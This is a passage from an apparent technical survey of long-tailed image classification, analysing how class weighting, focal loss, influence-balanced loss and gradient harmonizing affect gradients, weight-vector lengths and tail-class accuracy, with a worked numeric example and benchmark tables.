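Zhang (2021), in *You Only Need End-to-End Training for Long-Tailed Recognition*, attributes the differences between classes to the network's confidence. According to the paper, the length of the gradient for a class's row is proportional to the probability the network assigns to that class on its own examples, and inversely proportional to the probability it assigns to that class on other classes' examples.

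This claim does not follow from the formula the paper gives. A higher probability for the true class weakens the pull, as it does for a single example. That can lengthen the class-row gradient only if the push is stronger than the pull and lies along nearly the same line. But in that case, a higher probability on other classes' examples strengthens the push and also lengthens the gradient, so the two parts of the claim cannot both be true.

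The measurements behind the claim are easier to accept. Zhang trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200. Tail classes had lower probabilities on their own examples, shorter class-row gradients and shorter weight vectors than head classes. Class size alone can produce this pattern. In the example above, when predictions match the class frequencies, the head class has a true-class probability of 0.9 and a gradient length of 0.121, while the tail class has a probability of 0.01 and a gradient length of 0.013. The probability and gradient length rise together because both depend on π_k.

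Another result in the same paper supports the formula over the claim. When Zhang trained with a loss that enforces a margin between classes, the network became much less confident on head-class examples, but the gradients became more unequal and the head classes' weight vectors grew longer. If gradient length were proportional to confidence, the head classes' gradients should have shrunk.

The paper's version of the formula also divides the pull and the push by the number of examples in class k instead of in the whole batch. This removes the effect of class size. In the example, the gradients at the class frequencies would then have lengths of 0.13, 1.28 and 1.34. The tail class would have the longest gradient, which is the opposite of what Zhang measured.

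### From gradients to the length of the weight vectors

With plain gradient descent, a weight vector's final value equals its starting value minus the sum of its gradients, each multiplied by the learning rate. Unequal gradients can therefore cause lasting differences in the weights. Many researchers have found that after ordinary training, head classes have longer weight vectors than tail classes.

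*BBN* (2019) shows this for CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance ratio of 50, where the ten weight vectors were longer for larger classes. Zhang, Qin and colleagues found unequal lengths on ImageNet-LT, and *Equalization Loss v2* found them in a detector trained on LVIS. *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective* (2021) reports a larger gap in length on more imbalanced datasets.

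The length of a class's weight vector matters because the logit of class k is ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k + b_k, where θ_k is the angle between the weight vector w_k and the features h. When two classes have equal biases and the same positive cosine, the one with the longer vector gets the higher logit. Suppose a head vector and a tail vector are perpendicular and the biases are zero. If the vectors are equally long, the boundary between the two classes lies 45 degrees from each. If the head vector is three times as long, the boundary lies about 18 degrees from the tail vector, and the network assigns features on the head vector's side of it to the head class.

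The summed gradient on a class's weight vector grows with class size, but less than proportionally, because every example sends a gradient to every weight vector, not just to that of its own class. *Why Not Hyperparameter-Friendly Optimisation?* (Zhang, Li and Zhu, 2026) attributes the gap between classes to the number of updates. It states that the summed gradient is roughly proportional to class size, and that weight lengths and biases therefore grow in proportion too. In the first step of the example, however, the head vector's update is only twice as long as the tail vector's, whereas proportionality would make it 90 times as long. Measured weight lengths don't fit proportionality either. In the LVIS plot in *Equalization Loss v2*, the scale for the lengths runs from 0.2 to 1.2, a sixfold range, while the number of labelled objects per class varies by a factor of tens of thousands.

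A better explanation is that each step leaves the sum of all the weight vectors unchanged. If the weights start at zero, the sum stays at zero, so the head vector must be exactly as long as the sum of the others. With two classes, the two vectors are therefore always equally long, however imbalanced the data. With three or more, the head vector's length also depends on how closely the other vectors align. In the first step of the example, the middle and tail vectors both point mainly away from the head images, so the head vector's length of 0.601 is nearly the total of their lengths, 0.306 and 0.302. The head vector is longer because the smaller classes' vectors are all pushed away from the same images.

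There is some evidence that the gap in weight vector length contributes to poor accuracy on tail classes. τ-normalisation shortens the long weight vectors of a trained network relative to the short ones, without further training. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, this raised the recall of tail classes on ImageNet-LT from 8.8% to 31.4% and lowered that of head classes from 66.0% to 60.2%. On Places-LT, tail recall rose from 3.5% to 21.5%. The features stay the same, so the whole gain comes from changing the last layer. But rescaling favours tail classes whatever caused their low scores, so the gain does not prove that the difference in length caused them.

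Researchers disagree about how long the weight vectors should be. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing* (2022) calls the extra length of head-class vectors artificial, but warns that forcing all vectors to the same length might prevent the network from learning a better classifier. It favors softer limits, such as a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. Zhang, Li and Zhu instead require the scaling of the weight vectors to increase from head to tail when they retrain the last layer, reasoning that a short vector reflects a class the network has learned too little about.

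## Weighting the loss by class size

Class weighting multiplies the loss on each example by a number that depends on the example's class. If ω_k is the weight of class k and L_k its average loss, training minimises

L_ω = Σ_k ω_k π_k L_k

instead of Σ_k π_k L_k. The class-row gradient becomes

∂L_ω/∂w_k = −ω_k π_k a_k + Σ_{j≠k} ω_j π_j r_jk

The loss weight ω_k scales the pull class k's examples exert on their own class's weight vector. It also scales the push they exert on every other class's vector, because both come from the same examples. A large weight on a tail class therefore strengthens its pull but doesn't change the push it receives from head images. Only a smaller weight on the head class reduces that push.

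### Inverse-frequency weights

The simplest choice is to weight each class by the inverse of its size:

ω_k = N / (K n_k)

Every product ω_k π_k then equals 1/K, so L_ω is the unweighted average of the class losses. This makes it the natural training loss for balanced accuracy.

In the running example of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail examples, the weights are 0.37, 3.7 and 33.3. With uniform probabilities and perpendicular features, each class gets a pull of 0.222 and a total push of 0.222, and all three class-row gradients have length 0.272. For the tail class, weighting raises the pull from 0.007 to 0.222 but lowers the push only from 0.330 to 0.222, because the push from head images drops to about a third while the push from middle images grows almost four times.

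These weights also stop the first step from making the tail class worse. The biases don't change in that step because each class's weighted share equals its initial probability. If the features of every pair of classes have cosine similarity c, one step with learning rate η raises the tail logit on tail images by 0.222η(1 − c), which is positive whenever c < 1.

The balance holds only while the network predicts all classes equally well. In the same example, late in training, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on head images but only 0.3 on tail images. If inverse-frequency weights were applied from that point, the pull on the tail class would be 70 times the pull on the head class. Fixed weights correct for the number of examples in a class but not for how well the network has already learned it.

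Inverse-frequency weights also concentrate the loss on very few images. In the example, the ten tail images carry a third of the total weight, so any peculiarity they share has as much influence as all that the 900 head images share. Mini-batches add noise. In the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT, each image of the smallest class gets a weight of about 22. Most mini-batches of 128 contain no such image, but when one appears, it carries about 17% of an average batch's total weight, so the updates for that class are rare and large.

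### Milder weights

A common compromise is the inverse square root, with ω_k proportional to 1/√n_k. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, derived another from the idea that new examples of a class increasingly resemble the old ones. They picture all possible images of a class as a region of volume V, of which each example covers a volume of 1. If n − 1 examples cover an expected volume of E_{n−1}, the next one falls inside the covered part with probability E_{n−1}/V and otherwise adds 1. Hence

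E_n = 1 + β E_{n−1}, where β = (V − 1)/V

and, starting from E_1 = 1,

E_n = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β)

This is the effective number of examples, E_n, and the class weight is proportional to 1/E_n. Setting β = 0 gives every class the same weight, and letting β approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. With β = 0.99, a class counts for at most 100 examples, and the three classes in the running example count for about 100, 60 and 9.6.

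The table compares the weights, scaled so that the average over all 1,000 examples is 1:

| Weights | Head | Middle | Tail | Share of total weight on the 10 tail images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Inverse square root | 0.78 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| Effective number, β = 0.99 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 9% |
| Effective number, β = 0.999 | 0.47 | 3.3 | 28 | 28% |
| Inverse frequency | 0.37 | 3.7 | 33 | 33% |

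The overall scale of the weights also matters, because with plain gradient descent, halving all of them has the same effect as halving the learning rate. Cui et al. scale the weights to sum to the number of classes. In the example, this makes the inverse-frequency weights 0.03, 0.30 and 2.67, and every step about 12 times smaller than with the scaling in the table. Experiments in two papers may therefore have quite different step sizes even if both use "inverse-frequency weights" and the same learning rate.

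### How the weights perform

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem*, compared weighting schemes by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-100-LT for 200 epochs. The test set is balanced, so the figures are also balanced accuracies (in %):

| Weights | Imbalance ratio 50 | Imbalance ratio 100 | Imbalance ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain cross-entropy) | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
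| Inverse frequency | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| Inverse square root | 47.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |
| Effective number | 48.1 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| Their own method | 52.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 |

Inverse-frequency weights help a little at an imbalance ratio of 50 but lower performance by more than 11 percentage points at 200. Milder weights do better, but they never beat plain cross-entropy by more than three points.

The earlier experiments by Cui and colleagues show the same reversal. On CIFAR-100-LT, weights close to inverse frequency (β = 0.9999) reduced the error from 44.3% to 42.9% at an imbalance ratio of 10, but raised it from 65.2% to 74.5% at a ratio of 200. On CIFAR-10-LT, however, β = 0.9999 was the best setting at every ratio, and it reduced the error from 34.3% to 31.1% at a ratio of 200.

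Cui and his co-authors attribute the difference to CIFAR-100's finer class distinctions. Each of its classes should contain fewer distinct types of image than a CIFAR-10 class, which calls for a smaller β. The number of tail images may be a simpler explanation. At a ratio of 100, images of the rarest class get similar inverse-frequency weights in both datasets, about 22 in CIFAR-100-LT and 25 in CIFAR-10-LT, but that class has only 5 images in CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 50 in CIFAR-10-LT. A network can memorise five heavily weighted images without learning much about the class, whereas fifty give it a better chance of finding features that also occur in new images.

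### Equal class losses as a target

Wang and colleagues object that formulas based on class size do not define what the weights should achieve. They propose that all classes should end up with the same average loss. Their argument starts from neural collapse, a pattern observed late in training on balanced data. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread out with equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the weight vectors line up with these means. In this arrangement, every class has the same pattern of logits and therefore the same loss. They also prove that training cannot converge to this arrangement if the class losses remain unequal.

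Equal class losses are therefore necessary for neural collapse but do not guarantee it, because an untrained network that gives every class probability 1/K also has them.

To find the weights, the method minimises the following expression for each class, where L̄ is the average of the class losses and ω_k⁰ is a default weight:

(ω_k L_k − L̄)² + λ(ω_k − ω_k⁰)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

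ω_k = (L̄ L_k + λ ω_k⁰) / (L_k² + λ)

In their main experiments λ is zero, so the weight is L̄/L_k, and classes with a high loss get a low weight. With the late-training probabilities from the running example, the class losses are 0.010, 0.105 and 1.204, and the weights are about 44 for the head class, 4.2 for the middle class and 0.37 for the tail class. The formula equalises the weighted losses ω_k L_k, not the losses themselves.

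Such weights might also help because they largely cancel saturation. If training treats the weights as constants, each class's loss gradient is divided by that class's loss. When the network classifies an image confidently and correctly, the residual 1 − p_y and the loss −log p_y are nearly equal, so their ratio stays close to 1 however small they become. Easy classes therefore keep producing substantial gradients.

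A second factor favours tail classes. The method divides each class's weight by the number of mini-batches in which the class has appeared, then rescales the results. These experiments use mini-batches of 256 images, so the largest class in the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT appears in practically every batch and the smallest in about 11% of them. The smallest class's factor is therefore about nine times the largest class's, compared with 100 times under inverse-frequency weighting.

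At a ratio of 100, the loss-based weights alone reached 46.7% accuracy, the batch-count factor alone reached 45.4%, and the two together reached 47.9%. The batch-count factor is unrelated to the target of equal losses, so that target cannot explain the whole improvement. The method also trains with the ordinary loss first and switches to the weights partway through, which may help. On ImageNet-LT, the method raised overall accuracy from 44.1% to 46.4%, mostly through the medium classes, but accuracy on tail classes was still only 8.3%.

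### Down-weighted classes build up loss

Reducing the weight of a head class doesn't reduce its influence by the same factor, because the network then fits the class less well and its residuals grow. He (2024), in *Gradient Reweighting*, describes this feedback for a method that rescales the gradients directly. The method adds up the length of each class-row gradient over training and multiplies the current gradient of class k by

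(smallest accumulated length of any class) / (accumulated length of class k)

According to the supplement to *Gradient Reweighting*, smaller updates keep the head class's logit low on its own images, so the residual 1 − p_y stays large and the pull on the head vector grows again. The probability missing from the head class goes to the other classes, so head images also push the tail vectors harder.

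Ordinary class weights create the same feedback. Suppose again that the network has learned only how common each class is. With inverse-frequency weights, it gives every class a probability of 1/3 instead of its frequency. The residual on head images rises from 0.1 to 0.67, and the pull on the head class rises from 0.090 to 0.222, even though that class's weight is only 0.37. The push from head images on the tail class rises from 0.009 to 0.111. Weighting still helps the tail class at this point because the pull on it rises more, from 0.010 to 0.222.

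Rescaling the rows also cannot change the direction of a class's update, whereas class weights can. Rescaling multiplies the pull and push on a class by the same factor. After the first step of the running example, the factors would be 0.50, 0.99 and 1, so the tail vector's update would be unchanged and would still point mostly away from head images.

He counters the feedback by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit during training, a form of logit adjustment. On CIFAR-100-LT, this raised accuracy from 43.8% to 45.3% at an imbalance ratio of 100 and from 58.0% to 60.7% at a ratio of 10. The gain was larger at the ratio of 10, even though the feedback should be weaker when the imbalance is mild. Balanced softmax, which makes the same kind of logit correction without rescaling the gradients, scored 44.1% at the ratio of 100 and 59.4% at the ratio of 10. The correction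 seems to help for reasons other than countering the feedback, so the gain is weak evidence of how much harm the feedback does.

### Why the effect can fade

If the network can fit every training example, class weights may have no lasting effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018) first showed this for modern deep networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each and class weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of dogs to 256:1 in favour of cats. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions. Networks trained with different weights agreed on a test image about as often as networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points.

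Saturation explains much of this. For two classes, let d again be the true class's logit minus the other one's. Once d is large, the residual is close to exp(−d), and multiplying it by a weight ω gives

ω exp(−d) = exp(−(d − log ω))

The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift of log ω in the gap between the logits. In the running example, inverse-frequency weights give a tail image 90 times the weight of a head image, a shift of about 4.5. This shift is large when the gaps are around 5, but it is less than 5% of the gap if they grow to 100.

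Without regularisation, the gaps keep growing, because once a network classifies all training examples correctly, making its weights larger can always reduce cross-entropy further. For a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights converges under gradient descent to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This boundary depends on the positions of the examples, which loss weights don't change. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) use this tendency of gradient descent to explain the fading formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

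The maximum-margin solution can be bad for rare classes. Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, calculate its test error for classes with normally distributed features in many dimensions. In their model, noise from common-class examples comes to dominate the weight vectors of rare classes. The classifier can then fit all the rare training images and still fail on new ones, and a class weight whose effect fades does not prevent this.

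However, the convergence is slow because of saturation. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights, whereas practitioners typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs.

Regularisation can also preserve the effect of class weights. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps the logit gaps from growing without limit, and in these experiments it restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training but does not penalise large weights, did not. A ResNet still responded to class weights after 1,000 epochs when it used batch normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, but not when it was trained without it. The networks in the CIFAR-100-LT table above trained for only 200 epochs and with weight decay, a form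 of L2 regularisation, so the large effect that inverse-frequency weights had on them is consistent with these results.

### What weights change early in training

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied the period before the effect of weighting fades. They trained a small convolutional network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the two majority digits apart by step 40, majority from minority digits by step 150, and the two minority digits apart only at step 183. The loss on the minority digits rose at first, as expected from the gradients of the first steps. With inverse-frequency weights, the losses on majority and minority digits fell together, and the network made progress on all three distinctions by about step 70.

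To explain the order, they analyse a simplified model in which the feature vectors are free parameters that training can set to anything, and squared error replaces cross-entropy. They arrange the labels in a matrix with one row per class and one column per example, and subtract each column's mean. The singular value decomposition splits this matrix into independent patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Here the patterns correspond to the three distinctions. Starting from very small weights, the model learns pattern i after a time proportional to

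T_i = 1/σ_i

where σ_i is its singular value. If majority classes are R times as large as minority classes, the singular value for telling the majority classes apart is √R times the one for telling the minority classes apart. The minority distinction therefore takes √R times as long.

For R = 10, this predicts that the last distinction takes about 3.2 times as long to learn as the first. In the digit experiment, it took about 4.6 times as long. The theory also predicts that the distinction between majority and minority digits is learned soon after the first one, but the network learned it much later. So the theory predicts the order better than the timing, which is reasonable given that the network used cross-entropy, real images and the Adam optimizer.

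In the model, class weights multiply the learning speeds, and weighting each class by the inverse square root of its size nearly equalises them. The slowest pattern then takes at most 41% longer to learn than the fastest, whatever the imbalance ratio R. By the same formula, inverse-frequency weights would overcorrect, and the model would learn to tell the minority classes apart √R times sooner than the majority classes. In the first step of the running example, inverse-frequency weights made the rows exactly equal, but that calculation held the features fixed, whereas in this model the features and the last layer grow together. This joint growth may be one reason why inverse-square-root weights work better in practice, though the experiment with digits did not test them.

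The model has enough parameters to match every label exactly, so every residual is zero by the end of training. Multiplying zero by a class weight still gives zero, so the model reaches the same logits with or without weights. The weights affect only how the logits change during training, so whether they help depends on when training stops.

### Retraining only the last layer

When the network cannot fit all the examples, though, the class weights affect the result no matter how long training continues. Researchers often keep a trained backbone fixed and retrain only the last linear layer on a small set of new examples. If these examples outnumber the feature dimensions, some residuals usually remain, and training ends at a point that depends on the weights, where the examples' weighted gradients cancel.

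Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, derived the best weight for this setting. They consider two classes with normally distributed features and squared error, and try to minimise the error of the worse class. Let d be the number of feature dimensions, n_min the number of minority examples and r the ratio of majority to minority examples. Their formula for the weight of a minority example relative to a majority example can be written as

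ω* = r + (r − 1) · d / (2n_min − d)

The first term is the usual inverse-frequency weight. The second grows with the number of dimensions and vanishes when examples are plentiful. With 800 majority examples, 200 minority examples and 200 dimensions, the inverse-frequency weight is 4 and the best weight is 7. The extra weight is plausibly needed because a flexible layer partly memorises heavily weighted examples, which shrinks their residuals on the training set without helping much on new examples.

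The formula applies only if d is smaller than 2n_min. Beyond that point, no finite weight makes the two classes' errors equal, and the minority class always does worse. With squared error, weighting can therefore fail to balance the classes even when the layer has too few parameters to fit every example.

Stromberg and colleagues tested the formula with a ResNet-34 on photographs of faces, where 21% of the people had straight hair, and on a CIFAR-10 task with 91% trucks and 9% planes. They set d to the number of principal components, the directions of greatest variation, that accounted for 99% of the variance. They did not use the full number of features because most of them hardly varied. This gave d = 3 for the faces and d = 2 for the vehicles. With 20 retraining images of vehicles, the inverse-frequency weight is about 10 and the formula gives about 21.

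In the vehicle task, the formula's weight was closer to the best measured weight than inverse frequency was, and it gave a lower worst-class error. The formula was less accurate for the faces, although the best weight increased as the number of images fell, as predicted. Such small samples are noisy, since 20 vehicle images include only one or two planes.

In the theory, weighting also works better than discarding majority examples until the classes are equal in size, because discarding leaves fewer examples per dimension. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples changed a network's predictions but weighting did not, though their networks could fit the whole training set. For retraining the last layer, the threshold is the more serious obstacle on long-tailed data. In a two-class problem, a tail class with five images stays below the threshold only if the features have fewer than ten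 effective dimensions.

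## Weighting the loss by difficulty: focal loss and its rivals

Class weights are the same for every image of a class, however well the network already classifies it. Difficulty weights depend on p_y, the probability that the network currently gives the true class, so they differ between images and change during training. Focal loss, the best-known method of this kind, shifts weight from easy images to hard ones, while some later methods do the opposite.

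### Background patches in object detection

*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for one-stage object detectors, which classify about 100,000 locations in each image, nearly all of them background. Two-stage detectors avoid most of this imbalance because their first stage narrows the candidates to one or two thousand.

Most background locations are easy, but there are so many that their small gradients add up. Suppose 100,000 background locations each have a probability of 0.99 for the right answer, and 100 object locations have 0.5. The residuals then sum to 1,000 for background and 50 for objects. Focal loss reduces the background's share by multiplying cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p_y:

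ℓ = −(1 − p_y)^γ log p_y

With γ = 0 this is ordinary cross-entropy, and a larger γ discounts easy examples more strongly.

On COCO, a standard detection benchmark, Lin and colleagues found that training with plain cross-entropy and the usual starting weights diverged. Training succeeded when they set the initial biases so that every location had an object probability of 0.01, giving an average precision of 30.2. Adding the best class weight raised this to 31.1, and focal loss with γ = 2 reached 34.0. A different formula that also makes the loss on easy examples level off early scored 33.8 to 33.9, so the exact formula matters little.

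The best class weights also changed. Cross-entropy worked best with objects weighted three times as heavily as background, but focal loss at γ = 2 worked best with the reverse, apparently because focal loss alone more than corrected the imbalance.

It could do so because the background is one enormous class made up almost entirely of easy examples. Lin and his co-authors examined a trained detector and found that γ = 2 concentrated nearly all of the background's loss on a small fraction of locations, while the distribution of loss among object locations barely changed. Long-tailed classification has no comparable class; the largest in the severe version of CIFAR-100-LT has under 5% of the images.

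### The gradient of focal loss

Focal loss is a function of p_y alone, so its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a single number. Applying the general formula −f′(p_y) p_y to f(p) = −(1 − p)^γ log p gives

∂ℓ/∂w_k = F(p_y) (p_k − y_k) h, where F(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) log p

The first term of F is the weight on the loss. The second arises because the weight itself changes with p, and it is positive because log p is negative. For γ = 2, the values are:

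| p_y | Weight on the loss | Gradient factor F | Gradient size with cross-entropy | Gradient size with focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.98 | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.000006 |

The last two columns give the per-example gradient size for a feature vector whose absolute entries sum to 1. At p_y = 0.9, focal loss divides the loss by 100 but the gradient only by about 35. Below about p_y = 0.3, its gradient is slightly larger than cross-entropy's, even though its loss is smaller.

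The factor F is the same for head and tail classes. Like any loss that depends only on p_y, focal loss leaves the ratio of pull to push within one example unchanged. It can still change the balance for a class as a whole, because a class's pull and push come from different images.

### What focal loss does to a long-tailed dataset

The table shows what this means for the running example of 900 head, 90 middle and 10 tail images. It gives the sum of the per-example gradient sizes in each class, again with γ = 2:

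| Point in training | Loss | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform probabilities | Cross-entropy | 1,200 | 120 | 13 |
| | Focal | 1,119 | 112 | 12 |
| Probabilities equal to class frequencies | Cross-entropy | 180 | 164 | 20 |
| | Focal | 5 | 200 | 21 |
| Late (0.99, 0.9 and 0.3) | Cross-entropy | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| | Focal | 0.005 | 0.5 | 14 |
| All images at 0.99 | Cross-entropy | 18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
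| | Focal | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 |

At the start of training, every image is equally hard, so focal loss does not rebalance the classes. The strong initial push on the tail class is therefore almost the same as with cross-entropy.

Focal loss starts to help once the network has learned that the head class is common. With cross-entropy, a network that knows only the class frequencies settles at probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, where pull and push cancel. With focal loss, they cancel at about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. The network would still label every image "head", but by a smaller margin. Focal loss therefore favours rarer classes somewhat, without using class sizes.

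The effect is greatest late in training, when the head images are easy but the tail images are not. The pull on the tail class, measured as the sum of absolute residuals, stays at about 7, while the push falls from 9 to 0.13.

This advantage disappears once the network fits the tail images too. In the last two rows of the table, the head class's total is 90 times the tail class's with either loss. A network can reach this point by memorising ten tail images, even if it would misclassify new ones. Focal loss depends only on p_y for the training images, so memorised images count as easy.

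The example also assumes that all images of a class are equally hard. Zhu and colleagues point out that tail classes usually have a higher proportion of hard examples, but head classes still contain many, which limits what difficulty weighting can achieve. Suppose that late in training, 45 of the 900 head images have a p_y of only 0.2. With cross-entropy, the head class's total gradient is then 6.4 times the tail class's. Focal loss reduces this only to 6.0 times, because nearly all of the head class's gradient now comes from those 45 images.

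### Results on long-tailed benchmarks

In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, focal loss did worse than plain softmax with cross-entropy on two of three datasets. The figures are recall on test images, in %:

| Dataset | Loss | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Cross-entropy | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| | Focal | 64.9 | 36.5 | 8.2 | 43.6 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Cross-entropy | 75.3 | 66.2 | 60.0 | 64.7 |
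| | Focal | 73.6 | 64.7 | 57.5 | 62.7 |
| Places-LT | Cross-entropy | 38.5 | 18.3 | 3.5 | 22.7 |
| | Focal | 39.4 | 18.2 | 4.7 | 23.2 |

The gain on Places-LT is about the size of the variation between repeated runs of another method in the same study, so it may be due to chance. On the other two datasets, recall fell for head, medium and tail classes alike, so focal loss did not just move accuracy from one group to another. Focal loss may have lowered recall by making training examples saturate sooner. On balanced CIFAR-100, noise that sped up saturation also raised the test error.

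On smaller datasets the results are mixed. For an imbalance ratio of 100, Park and colleagues list accuracies of 70.4% for focal loss and 70.9% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10-LT, and 38.4% and 38.1% on CIFAR-100-LT.

Methods with similar average accuracy can still differ greatly on individual classes. On CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 50, Park and colleagues found that focal loss raised the average accuracy of the three rarest classes from 57.8% to 74.3%. It also lowered accuracy on cats, a class with 1,357 training images, from 80.3% to 59.2%.

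They also tested a "step" version of the dataset, with five classes of 5,000 images and five of 100. On this version, focal loss raised the average accuracy of the small classes only from 43.9% to 45.8%. They take this as evidence that most hard examples belong to the majority classes. That would explain the small gain, but then the gain should also have been small on the long-tailed version, where the rarest classes improved a great deal.

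### Dividing by the gradient size

Park and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from Lin and colleagues and reduce the weight of hard examples. They argue that many head images lie among the sparse images of a tail class, and that a network with enough capacity will bend its decision boundary around each of them. The boundary then becomes complicated and moves into the tail class's region. Their influence-balanced loss divides the loss on each example by the per-example gradient size:

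ℓ_IB = λ_y · (−log p_y) / (2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁)

Here λ_y is a class weight proportional to 1/n_y. Park and colleagues add 0.001 to the denominator because dividing by a gradient size close to zero would be numerically unstable.

The method starts from the influence function, which estimates how much a model's weights would change if one training example were removed. It multiplies the example's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Park and colleagues drop the inverse Hessian because it is the same for every example. But the inverse Hessian can stretch gradients more in some directions than in others, so the examples with the largest gradients need not be the most influential.

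The influence function also assumes that training has nearly converged, so training has two phases. In the CIFAR experiments, the network trained for 100 epochs with ordinary cross-entropy and then 100 with the new loss. The study tried switching at different points from epoch 0 to epoch 120, and epoch 100 worked best.

If training treats the denominator as a fixed number, every example's gradient on the last layer has the same size, apart from the class weight and the small constant. The division alone would then hurt the tail class. In the running example, the totals late in training would change from 18, 18 and 14 to 900, 90 and 10, because saturation would no longer shrink the head class's total. The class weight corrects this by making the three totals equal. Unlike inverse-frequency weights alone, this combination keeps the classes balanced as some become easier than others. It also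 limits the influence of the 45 hard head images in the earlier example. They would have 5% of the head class's total, and the tail images together would have 20 times as much as those 45.

If training also differentiates the denominator, the effect on hard examples reverses. The loss is then proportional to −log p_y / (2(1 − p_y)), and the factor on the cross-entropy gradient is

1/(2(1 − p_y)) + p_y log p_y / (2(1 − p_y)²)

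This factor falls from 0.5 for the hardest examples to 0.25 for the easiest, so hard examples gain weight relative to easy ones. To reduce the influence of hard examples, an implementation therefore needs to treat the denominator as a constant when computing gradients.

The reported results are good (accuracy in %):

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Influence-balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
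| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 100 | 38.1 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ratio 100 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 65.4 |

On the step version of CIFAR-10, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 72.2% for the small classes and fell from 94.8% to 91.1% for the large classes.

Much of the influence-balanced loss's gain may come from introducing class weights late in training, so it is less clear how much comes from dividing by the gradient size. A margin loss that also starts its class weights late scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10-LT and 42.0% on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, close to the influence-balanced loss's scores.

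Park and colleagues also tried replacing the whole denominator with 0.001, and accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT dropped from 78.2% to 64.9%. But this multiplies the cross-entropy by 1,000, so training may have failed because the steps were too large. Adding focal loss to the division in the second phase gave 79.8% on CIFAR-10-LT at a ratio of 100, slightly more than the influence-balanced loss alone. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that hard examples should generally get less weight.

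### Reducing the weight of both extremes

Li, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Gradient Harmonized Single-stage Detector*, proposed a compromise. They sorted a trained detector's candidate locations by the size of their residuals, g = |p − y|. Most were very easy, but the very hard examples outnumbered the moderately hard ones. They regard the very hard examples as outliers, because these remain hard after training has converged. Forcing the detector to fit them could make it worse on everything else.

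Their gradient harmonizing mechanism gives less weight to examples whose difficulty is common. It divides the range of g from 0 to 1 into M equal bins and counts the examples in each. An example in a bin with R examples gets the weight

β = N / (R M)

where N is the total number of examples. The weights in each occupied bin therefore sum to N/M, whether the bin holds ten examples or ten thousand. The mechanism recomputes the counts during training, using a moving average to smooth out differences between mini-batches.

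In the running example, g is 1 − p_y. At the start, all images fall into the same bin, so the weights are equal and have no effect. Late in training, each class has its own bin, and the weights are proportional to 1/900, 1/90 and 1/10. These are the inverse-frequency weights, obtained without using the class labels. The match requires every image in a class to be equally hard, which is never true of real classes.

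On COCO, the mechanism with 30 bins reached an average precision of 35.8, compared with 35.6 for focal loss and 28.6 for cross-entropy. The cross-entropy baseline was weak, since Lin and colleagues had reached 30.2 with smaller images. The comparison with focal loss is more informative and shows almost no benefit from also reducing the weight of very hard examples. Li and colleagues write that the best distribution of gradients remains hard to define.

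Their tests cover only object detection, and treating very hard examples as outliers is riskier on long-tailed data. If a network fails on most images of hundreds of tail classes, those images may crowd into the bin for the hardest examples. The mechanism cannot distinguish correctly labelled images of rare classes from mislabelled images, so it would reduce their weight too.

*Decoupled Gradient Harmonized Detector for Partial Annotation* (2020) addresses this problem for images of cells in which only some cells have labels. It separates examples with unreliable labels from clean ones and counts examples by difficulty within each group. Very hard examples then get less weight if their labels are unreliable and more weight if their labels are clean. This requires a way to identify unreliable labels, which p_y alone does not provide.

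### Combining confidence with class frequency

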